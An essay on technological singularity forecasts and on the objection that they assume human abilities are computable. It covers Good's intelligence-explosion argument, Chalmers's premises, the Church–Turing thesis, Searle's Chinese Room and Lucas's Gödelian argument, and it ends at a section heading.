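# Singularity forecasts and the assumption that human abilities are computable

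## The forecasts and the objection to them

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and keeps rising so fast that people cannot foresee the results. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it widely known with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Many people who expect a singularity also name a year for it.

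Critics object that these forecasts assume that the human mind does everything by running an algorithm, and that enough processing power will therefore reproduce it. The main advocates of this objection are the logician Selmer Bringsjord and the engineer Robert J. Marks. Judging the objection requires a little theory of computation, because much of the dispute is about what "computable" means and how much the word leaves unspecified.

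### Good's argument and the dates

The usual reason for expecting a singularity is an argument from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

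Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the reasoning into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Good's point about machine designers supports the last premise. It doesn't support the claim that machines will reach the human level, because Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine that has already been built. The objection from computability is to that starting point.

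Good considered it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

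In a 1996 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast the singularity for 2021. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) copies the key passage. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once machines as able as people do the research, each doubling lets them finish the next two years' work in half the time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Yudkowsky calculated the 2021 date from this series, the computing speeds of the time, and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. He later marked the essay obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

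Kurzweil's dates are the most famous. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil's 2005 book gives 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Kurzweil calculates his dates from trends in processing power.

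The dates that Good and the young Yudkowsky predicted have passed without a singularity. The period Vinge predicted has not yet ended. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said the singularity was already under way.

### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. In the book chapter that Mind Matters News published as *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook*, Marks gives the examples of a recipe for chocolate cake and directions to his house. He allows an algorithm to include chance, as the rules of Monopoly include dice.

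In the 1930s, logicians needed something more exact than this to prove that certain problems have no algorithm. They started from the idea of an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for such a method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able, at least in principle, to carry it out with only paper and pencil. And it must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

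Alan Turing turned this informal idea into an imaginary machine in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless paper tape, divided into squares, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write or erase, which way to move the tape, and which state to enter next. The machine can run for any length of time. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine on its tape. Programmers now call such a description a program, and the universal machine is the logical model of nearly every digital computer.

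A task is Turing-computable if a Turing machine can carry it out. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Logicians accept it largely because several quite different definitions of calculation turned out to cover the same set of functions. It is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, since "following fixed rules" is an informal notion. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition.

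Some tasks can be stated exactly but have no algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H did this correctly in every case. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H's output is "stops", D runs for ever; if it is "never stops", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist. The logician Martin Davis formulated the problem in the early 1950s, though textbooks often credit it to Turing.

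This proof rules out a single program that handles every case, but people and programs can still settle a great many particular cases. The proof also does not cover every conceivable machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A notional machine that did each step in half the time of the one before could finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and so could compute the halting function. Logicians call a machine with such powers a hypercomputer, and nobody has built one. More important for the argument about minds, people are not known to be able to solve the halting problem in general. It is a clear case of a non-computable task, but an objector still has to find a human ability that is non-computable.

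### Why the thesis does not make minds computers

Both sides of the dispute have drawn conclusions from the Church–Turing thesis that it does not support. The thesis is about effective methods, which by definition require no insight or ingenuity, so it leaves open whether a machine could supply them. The philosopher John Searle nevertheless wrote in 1992 that, given the thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain. He reasoned that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Church and Turing did not argue for this. Whether a Turing machine can simulate an actual brain depends on the laws of physics.

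The philosopher Jack Copeland named this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. People commit it when they conclude that minds are computational from the thesis alone, or from the thesis and the assumption that the brain is some kind of mechanism. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Gualtiero Piccinini finds what may be the earliest example in the work of John von Neumann. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini recalls that he was astonished to find the fallacy in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia of the philosophy of science. According to the printed text, if the thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation "and can reproduce mental processes". The first claim is roughly right, but the second needs a further premise, either that mental processes are computations or that a universal computer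 can simulate any finite physical system. The latter premise, called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis and remains open.

Marks overextends the thesis in the other direction. In the radio interviews collected in Mind Matters News' *School Shooters, the AI Church, and Patents*, he cites it as the reason even future computers can do only computable things. The thesis concerns people calculating by rote and sets no limit on machines. Marks is still right about digital computers, because each is equivalent to a Turing machine with a limited tape. His conclusion would need a separate argument to cover a machine that used some unfamiliar physical process.

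### Computable, tractable, known

People who argue about the singularity often confuse the claims that a task is computable, that it is tractable, and that somebody knows an algorithm for it. A task is tractable if a computer could do it with the time and memory that might be available in practice. Many computable tasks are intractable, at least by the obvious method.

A formula of elementary logic, made up of simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", is a tautology if it is true whichever of the simple statements are true. The truth-table method tests this by checking every combination, and *n* statements have 2ⁿ of them. For 100 statements that makes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, which would take a computer checking a billion billion rows a second some 40,000 years. The task is therefore computable, but this method is useless for long formulas. A cleverer method may do far better on the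 same formula. Better hardware and methods can make a computable task practical, but they cannot make a non-computable task computable.

Recognising faces shows how a task can be computable while nobody knows the algorithm. Marks lists it among the things that both people and AI can do. In 1965 no programmer could have written a program that did it as people do, but the task did not become computable at some later date. It had been computable all along, and researchers had not yet found a way to do it. A missing algorithm is thus weak evidence that none exists. Marks sometimes argues as if it were strong evidence: if you cannot formulate an algorithm for your experience of biting into a lemon, he writes, you cannot write software to duplicate it. That is true of a programmer today, and it leaves open whether an algorithm is there to find. (He has other reasons for treating experience as a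 special case, chiefly that no description of a taste can convey it to someone born without the sense.)

Forecasters make the opposite mistake when they assume that because human abilities are computable, machines will soon have them. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, objected in 2010 to dates extrapolated from hardware progress. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software, because "we have to find the right algorithms" and nobody had come close. Faster processors directly affect which algorithms are practical to run, but they help researchers find new ones only to the extent that they can be used in the search.

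### The objection step by step

The idea that an algorithm could produce every part of human intelligence is as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College under that name. They planned to proceed on "the conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it (quoted in Rapaport, 2022, *Will AI Succeed?*). Two of the four were mathematicians, and in mathematics a conjecture is a statement that is thought to be true but has not been proved.

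Decades later, the idea was widely accepted among people trying to build thinking machines. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop, held by the computer company Thinking Machines, whose participants generally agreed that algorithms are central to the existence of minds. He also remarks that nobody should have expected participants in a workshop titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" to favour the arguments against machine intelligence. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the idea.

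The objection starts from this gap between what researchers assumed and what anyone had shown:

1. Forecasters of a singularity predict that computers will match human intelligence and then far exceed it.
2. Computers run algorithms and do nothing else, so a computer can match a human ability only if some algorithm can produce that ability.
3. The forecasts therefore depend on the *computability premise*: an algorithm can produce the human abilities that the forecast concerns.
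4. The forecasters take their dates from the growth of computing power, so the forecasts also depend on the *processing premise*: that growth will bring those abilities within reach of machines.
5. Nobody has proved the computability premise.
6. More computing power lets a computer do the same computations sooner and makes no new function computable, so growth in power cannot stand in for the missing proof.
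7. The forecasts are therefore unsupported.

Step 6 is Marks's point. He says in the interviews that future computers will be faster and have more memory, but that today's machines could do the same work given more time. He likes a remark by a head of the Allen Institute for AI, who compared AI to a pencil, since a person with paper and a million or a billion years could work out whatever a program does. Turing's analysis confirms this for any digital computer with enough memory. But the point matters only for abilities that have no algorithm. Where an algorithm exists, more speed may be enough to make a useless method useful.

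Doubts about the two premises also affect different forecasts. Chalmers defended a version of the argument in which human-level AI arrives "within centuries", and he did not use hardware trends to set a date. That version does not need the processing premise, at least in the form that supplies a year. A longer timeline is less help in avoiding the computability premise, since extra centuries do not help a computer with a task that has no algorithm.

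Vinge acknowledged that his forecast depended on the assumption that human abilities are computable. If the critiques of machine intelligence by Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose were valid, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, and the world would be left with very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

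Marks and Bringsjord go further than the seven steps, because they think the computability premise is false. Marks concludes that superintelligence "is never going to happen", and some critics add that belief in a singularity is a matter of faith. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who drafted the "Yes" side of a debate book with Bringsjord, replies that computability is a logical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that a human ability is non-computable. No such argument is as generally accepted as the halting proof. Rapaport concludes only that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail, which is not a reason to think it will succeed.

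His reply counts against the claim that the premise is false, but it doesn't affect the numbered argument, because step 5 requires only that the premise be unproved. That argument's weak point is the move from "nobody has proved the computability premise" to "the forecasts are unsupported". Hardly any forecast about the world rests on proof. Engineers and economists rely on evidence, and a premise can have a great deal of evidence in its favour while remaining, as the Dartmouth group put it, a conjecture.

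## Whether the forecasts need every human ability to be algorithmic

The third step of the objection is that forecasts of a singularity depend on the computability premise. A forecast that doesn't need the premise is not weakened if the premise is unproved or even false. Chalmers thinks the argument for a singularity doesn't need it. He stated the argument as explicit premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong, and none of them requires the AI to be a computer.

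### The three premises and their conditions

Chalmers calls his three premises equivalence (human-level AI), extension (AI beyond any human) and amplification (AI far beyond that). He allows centuries for the first step, a span he calls "before long", and decades for each later step. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

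Each premise in Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a ban on the research. The lack of such a capacity is not a defeater. So if some human abilities had no algorithm, and if this made human-level AI impossible, Chalmers's equivalence premise would be false.

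Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm, so these methods should soon lead beyond the human level. Copying a brain may not, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers supports the amplification premise with Good's argument and the added assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. That assumption could fail if the returns diminish. The computability objection applies mainly to the equivalence premise, for which Chalmers gives two arguments.

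### Copying the brain

The first is the emulation argument. A brain emulation simulates the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, at least approximately.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. But being such a machine doesn't make the brain a computer, because a physical system could obey exact laws and still behave in a way that no algorithm could reproduce.

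Chalmers's argument that people will be able to emulate the brain assumes that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes. If the simulator is a digital computer, this assumption is very nearly the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which remains open. The argument for emulation on digital computers therefore includes the computability premise as an assumption about physics.

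Some critics accept that human abilities are computable but think the brain is too complex to model. Chalmers gave them a rough timetable in a 2012 reply to commentaries on his singularity paper. He expected scientists to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science.

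The step from emulation to AI follows almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

### Repeating evolution

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, people can too. Human designers have foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do it much faster. Someone might reply that evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore restates the argument to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", making explicit the claim an opponent would have to deny.

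Luck in the evolution of intelligence is harder to rule out than Chalmers first supposed. In one of the commentaries, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so its evolution on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers replied that this effect does not undermine the evidence from intelligence that evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses. But he accepted that the doubts were serious enough to make the evolution argument secondary to the emulation argument.

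Even without this problem, the evolution argument would give little support to the computability premise. Evolution worked with chemistry and living tissue. Its success shows that some physical process can produce human intelligence, but not that there is an algorithm for that process.

### Machines that are not digital computers

Chalmers replies to the computability objection that an AI need not be "a computational system at all". Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards them as physical. If brains can use such processes, Chalmers argues, engineers might build an artificial system that uses them too. Chalmers gave Bringsjord much the same answer in 2012.

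The reply is logically sound, because the objection is about computers and Chalmers's premises are about artificial systems of any kind. However, the reply gives a forecaster much less evidence to work with. Nobody has identified a non-algorithmic process that the brain uses to think, and nobody has built a machine that exploits one, so there is no record of progress from which to estimate when such machines might arrive. Chalmers's general confidence in science allows him to say "within centuries", but it would not support a date as specific as 2045.

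Another route to greater-than-human intelligence is to enhance living brains. Vinge listed biological improvement of the human intellect among the ways a singularity might begin, and Chalmers mentions genetic changes, drugs, surgery and even education. People with enhanced brains would keep any non-algorithmic abilities they already had, so this route does not need the computability premise. Chalmers expects it to be a first stage at best, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit how far anyone can improve it. Vinge thought that even this route depended indirectly on better computers.

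A forecaster who does mean digital computers can also claim less than critics often suppose, because a computer can reproduce an ability if some algorithm turns the same inputs into the same outputs, whether or not the brain uses an algorithm. Rapaport explains in *How minds can be computational systems* (1998) that an ability may be computable even if the mind does not compute it. He compares the mind to the solar system. A computer can work out the planets' positions from Kepler's laws, but the planets arguably do not calculate anything. Human minds might likewise work non-algorithmically even if computers could reproduce everything they do.

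The critic has to show that no algorithm could produce the brain's results, even by a different method. Evidence that neurons do not work like a digital processor does not show this, because it concerns how the brain produces those results.

### One ability that improves itself

If even one human intellectual ability had no algorithm, a digital computer could not be Good's ultraintelligent machine or the AI that Kurzweil expects by 2029, since each has to match people at all of them. Chalmers shows that an intelligence explosion needs much less.

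He replaces intelligence with two more specific abilities, *G* and *H*. The ability *G* must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Programming is his main example. The ability *H* is something people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of reasoning, and raising *G* far enough must be able to raise *H* to any level.

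Suppose that people can build a machine whose programming ability is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. If *G* is self-amplifying, that machine can build one at least δ times as good as itself, and so on. After *n* generations, programming ability is at least δⁿ times the human level. Even if each generation improves by only 10 per cent (δ = 1.1), programming ability passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. The process only has to last long enough to raise *G* to the required level, and *H* rises with it.

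This version also avoids having to define general intelligence. One participant in a debate on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog objected that IQ is no use for extrapolating beyond people. The participant's example was that a few lines of code could beat anyone at recalling strings of digits in the 1970s, yet this brought nobody closer to a self-driving car or a cure for cancer. Chalmers doesn't need to put machines on an IQ scale, but he still has to assume that programming ability correlates with other abilities, and he regards the strength of such correlations as an open question. He finds a correlation with scientific ability more plausible than one with happiness, though a brilliant designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

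The forecasts therefore need only a weaker computability premise. For a digital computer to start an intelligence explosion, *G* must have an algorithm, and so must any *H* that the computer is supposed to acquire, but other human abilities need not. If no algorithm could reproduce a certain kind of religious insight, for example, a computer could still become a far better programmer than any human, and then a far better chemist.

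A critic can therefore make a stronger case by attacking *G* itself. If writing really good programs took some non-algorithmic form of creativity, the process would never start. Vinge imagined a failure of this kind, in which nobody could automate hardware design. If scientific discovery had no algorithm, that would also be a serious objection, because a computer that could improve only its own programming would be much less interesting. But the critic has to show that one of these particular abilities is non-algorithmic, not just that there is something computers can't do.

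### Behaviour and understanding

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence "is to be measured wholly in terms of behaviour" and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He believes that a good enough emulation would have a mind, but he doesn't want the argument for a singularity to depend on this. He reasons that a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

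*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the Chinese Room, the best-known argument about what such a measure leaves out. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Researchers at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", even though that isn't stated in the story.

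Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese symbols. He identifies each symbol purely by its shape, looks up what to do, and passes other symbols out. He doesn't know that he is receiving stories and questions and returning answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

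The most common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In a second reply, which is closer to Chalmers's emulation argument, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the pattern of firing, but Searle thought it absurd to say that they understood Chinese, or that the man and the pipes together did. He argued that such a simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but not the brain's causal powers. Rapaport objects that Searle never says what these powers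 are, except that they produce understanding and other mental states.

Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese Room argument, but forecasts about what machines will *do* don't depend on who is right. Searle assumes that a program can answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, and therefore that this ability is computable. If he is right, a computer might do everything that people do and understand none of it. Vinge therefore gave Searle's argument too much weight when he named him among the critics who, if they were right, might rule out a singularity.

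Searle made this explicit when he reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. For the sake of argument, he accepted everything Kurzweil predicted about the power and achievements of computers. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second and scored each final position using, according to IBM, about 8,000 factors. In Searle's view, Deep Blue won without knowing anything about chess, since its symbols could just as well have stood for dance steps.

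*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen objections to the idea of conscious digital machines. Only three concern which inputs a system can turn into which outputs, including the objection that consciousness requires some non-computable ability. The other eleven concern how a system is organised or what it is made of, so someone could hold any of them and still expect computers to outperform people at every task.

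### Mind uploading

Some forecasts do need machines to have experiences. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines, and in the 1999 book he wrote that "we will be software, not hardware". One way to do this would be mind uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. Its appeal is that the person would go on living without a body that ages.

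Uploading needs a demanding form of the computability premise because it has to reproduce the brain's workings. Chalmers notes that if a neuron turned inputs into outputs in a way that no computer could simulate, no algorithm could duplicate those workings. Engineers trying to preserve a particular person have much less freedom to depart from them than engineers who only want a system that does chemistry better than any human, who can look for a completely different method.

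Even if neurons are computable, a person would survive uploading only if the upload were conscious and were the same person as the original. Chalmers says that if the upload is not conscious, the person has arguably ceased to exist. No behavioural test could settle whether it was conscious, because it would say that it was in either case. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on whether it is biological. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

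Searle compares uploading to a computer simulation of digestion, which could not digest a real pizza however perfect it was. He accepts that people might one day build an artificial device that causes consciousness, as they have built artificial hearts, but only after finding out how the brain does it. He writes that more computing power "moves us not one bit closer" to a conscious machine. Over a quarter of a century later, the possibility of machine consciousness remains a conjecture even to researchers who favour it. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, supposes that consciousness is a property of certain computational systems and proposes a long-term research programme to investigate the idea.

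Marks's example of biting into a lemon also applies here. If no algorithm can produce the experience of a sour taste, an uploaded person would never taste a lemon again, but a machine might still be able to design a better lemonade.

### Causes outside physics

Some objections about consciousness remain even when intelligence is measured by behaviour. Chalmers thinks that perhaps the most important is that the brain is not a mechanical system at all. On this view, which goes back to Descartes, some parts of the mind are non-physical and affect what the brain and body do, so a machine without them would behave differently from a person. Engineers might be able to use Penrose's quantum effects in a machine because those effects are physical, but they could not do the same with a non-physical process. If they could not create or emulate it in some other way, human-level AI might be impossible.

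Chalmers believes that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but he finds little evidence for the non-physical causes this objection requires. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, though he does not regard the matter as "entirely settled", given how little anyone knows about the brain and consciousness. His argument for human-level AI is therefore probabilistic, and it leaves a small chance that the critics are right.

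### Who has to prove what

Rapaport thinks critics need much more than the possibility that some human ability is not computable. A programmer can show that an ability is computable by writing a program and comparing its behaviour with the human ability, but a critic who says it is not computable needs a proof like the one for the halting problem. Rapaport objects to arguments that list the hard things people do and conclude that computers can't do them because no known method of computing is good enough. The failure of known methods doesn't show that every possible method would fail. Before calculus was invented, the same reasoning would have led to the false conclusion that nobody would ever explain the motion of the planets.

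He is right about that fallacy, but his own position has two weaknesses. First, he says that AI will fall short only if some essential aspect of cognition "can be shown" to be non-computable, but an ability could be non-computable even if no one can show it. No algorithm could solve the halting problem even before logicians proved it.

The second weakness follows from Rapaport's own point that "cognition" is too vague a notion for a mathematical proof, so nobody can prove it non-computable until they have made some aspect of it precise. If so, the lack of an accepted proof is roughly what we would expect whether or not cognition is computable, and it is little evidence either way. Rapaport also suggests that features which resist computation might turn out not to be part of cognition. That may be reasonable in particular cases, but applied generally it would make his thesis impossible to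 refute.

Critics reply that a lack of disproof is not support. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) complains that computational theories of mind assume a Turing machine could carry out the human brain's psychological processes, when this is at best an open question. Forecasters also cannot appeal to a consensus among those who study the mind. According to *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026), cognitive scientists mostly assume that a Turing machine could not carry out all of these processes, though it calls this a tacit assumption and an intuitive conviction.

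A few critics have tried to supply a proof. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, argues that no Turing machine can completely model human intelligence, but he has to assume a "weak soundness hypothesis". *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) instead combines an argument from mathematical logic with observations about conscious experience and about differences between brains and digital computers. Rapaport would say that only the logical argument is of the right type.

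That is too strict, because a claim that people have a non-computable ability has two parts: that no algorithm can do a certain task, which is indeed a matter for mathematics, and that people can do it, which is a matter of evidence. For the halting problem, the first part has been proved but the second has not been established. A critic who says that machines will never match people has to show both parts, and also that the forecast concerns the ability in question.

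Forecasters also have a burden of proof, since they are making a positive claim about the future. A working program shows that the task it performs is computable. In 1998, Rapaport could already point to programs for much of reasoning and game playing, and for parts of language and vision. Such successes are evidence that other abilities are computable, but the evidence is weaker for abilities that are less similar. The critic Stuart Dreyfus compared optimism about AI to the belief that someone climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. To answer him, a forecaster has to give a reason to think the remaining abilities are of the same kind as those computers already have.

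### The forecasts that still carry the premise

Chalmers's forecast does not need every human ability to be computable, because he allows any kind of artificial system and centuries to build it. If a forecast gives a year based on the growth of computing power, the abilities it predicts must be ones that digital computers can have, because trends in digital processors can't be used to predict when engineers could build a machine that used some unknown physical process. Vinge's forecast, Kurzweil's, and the one Yudkowsky later abandoned are all of this kind.

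Kurzweil's forecasts depend most heavily on the assumption that every human ability is algorithmic. He predicts that machines will do everything people can do, bases his dates on processing power, and expects people to become software. In his 1999 book he supported the first of these claims with the Church–Turing thesis, which he took to mean that "all problems that a human being can solve" reduce to algorithms. Searle replied that this was "simply wrong", because the thesis is only about problems that have an algorithmic solution. Kurzweil's argument was in effect circular, since his reading of the thesis already assumed that human abilities are computable.

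A forecaster could keep the same date but assume much less by predicting only that digital computers will surpass people at programming and AI research by then. Critics would then have to argue about those two abilities in particular. The forecaster would still need to show that the abilities are tractable as well as computable, and that the expected growth in computing power is enough to achieve them by that date.

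## Mathematical arguments that minds exceed machines

Two well-known arguments against the computability premise start from mathematical theorems rather than from the current limits of computers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer could prove. Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation that no machine can create a machine of a more powerful kind, which would prevent Good's intelligence explosion. Critics accept the theorems but question whether they imply anything about people.

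### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and about adding and multiplying them. A computer can apply these rules and print the system's theorems one by one. Conversely, logicians can turn any program that prints statements of arithmetic into a formal system that proves those statements and their logical consequences. A limit on formal systems is therefore a limit on computers that prove theorems.

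A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. The first theorem, in a form later strengthened by the logician J. B. Rosser, shows that there is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second shows that F cannot prove its own consistency.

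Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be about what F can prove. He then constructed a statement, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also verify that proof and so prove that G(F) is provable. That is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which makes G(F) true.

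A stronger formal system can often prove what a weaker one can't. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives consistency as an example. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a richer system, can prove it. Second-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on without end.

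### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of the mind. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as a truth.
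3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of that person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

One could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but this would produce a different machine with its own Gödel statement. Lucas also considered a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which would keep adding its latest Gödel statement for ever. Its builders would have to specify this infinite series by a finite rule, and he argued that a person could use the rule to construct a statement that the machine still couldn't prove.

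Turing had objected that people make mistakes too, and that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must name a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do.

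Even if Lucas is right, a singularity may still be possible. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he admitted that the question they fail on is "niggling, even trivial". A machine that could not prove its own Gödel statement might still be a far better programmer than any human, which would be enough to start an intelligence explosion of the kind Chalmers describes.

### How anyone could know that F is consistent

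Most critics reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To assert G(F) itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. Lucas saw this difficulty. He wrote, "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are," and then asked what right anyone has to say even that.

Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas needs F to capture all of a person's mathematical reasoning, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that such a system might be as complex as the brain. If human reasoning corresponded to a sound system F (one that proves only truths), people could prove the conditional statement but not the consistency of F, and as far as anyone can tell, this is true of people.

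Koellner illustrates the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis is added to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, so nobody could see whether the system was consistent. A person who could tell whether *any* given system was consistent could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because he set out to prove that people can do something no Turing machine can.

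In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to show that people could recognise F as sound. He argued that they would see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, because mathematicians don't rely on rules they find "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers objects that a system equivalent to a human mind need not resemble a list of axioms and rules. It could be a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert the network into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the network, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

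Someone might instead learn from brain science that he is a particular formal system, F. Chalmers replies that this would use information from outside F. Someone who is F can learn from an outside source that F is consistent without creating a contradiction, since Gödel's theorem concerns only what F can prove by itself.

### Human error and the ideal mathematician

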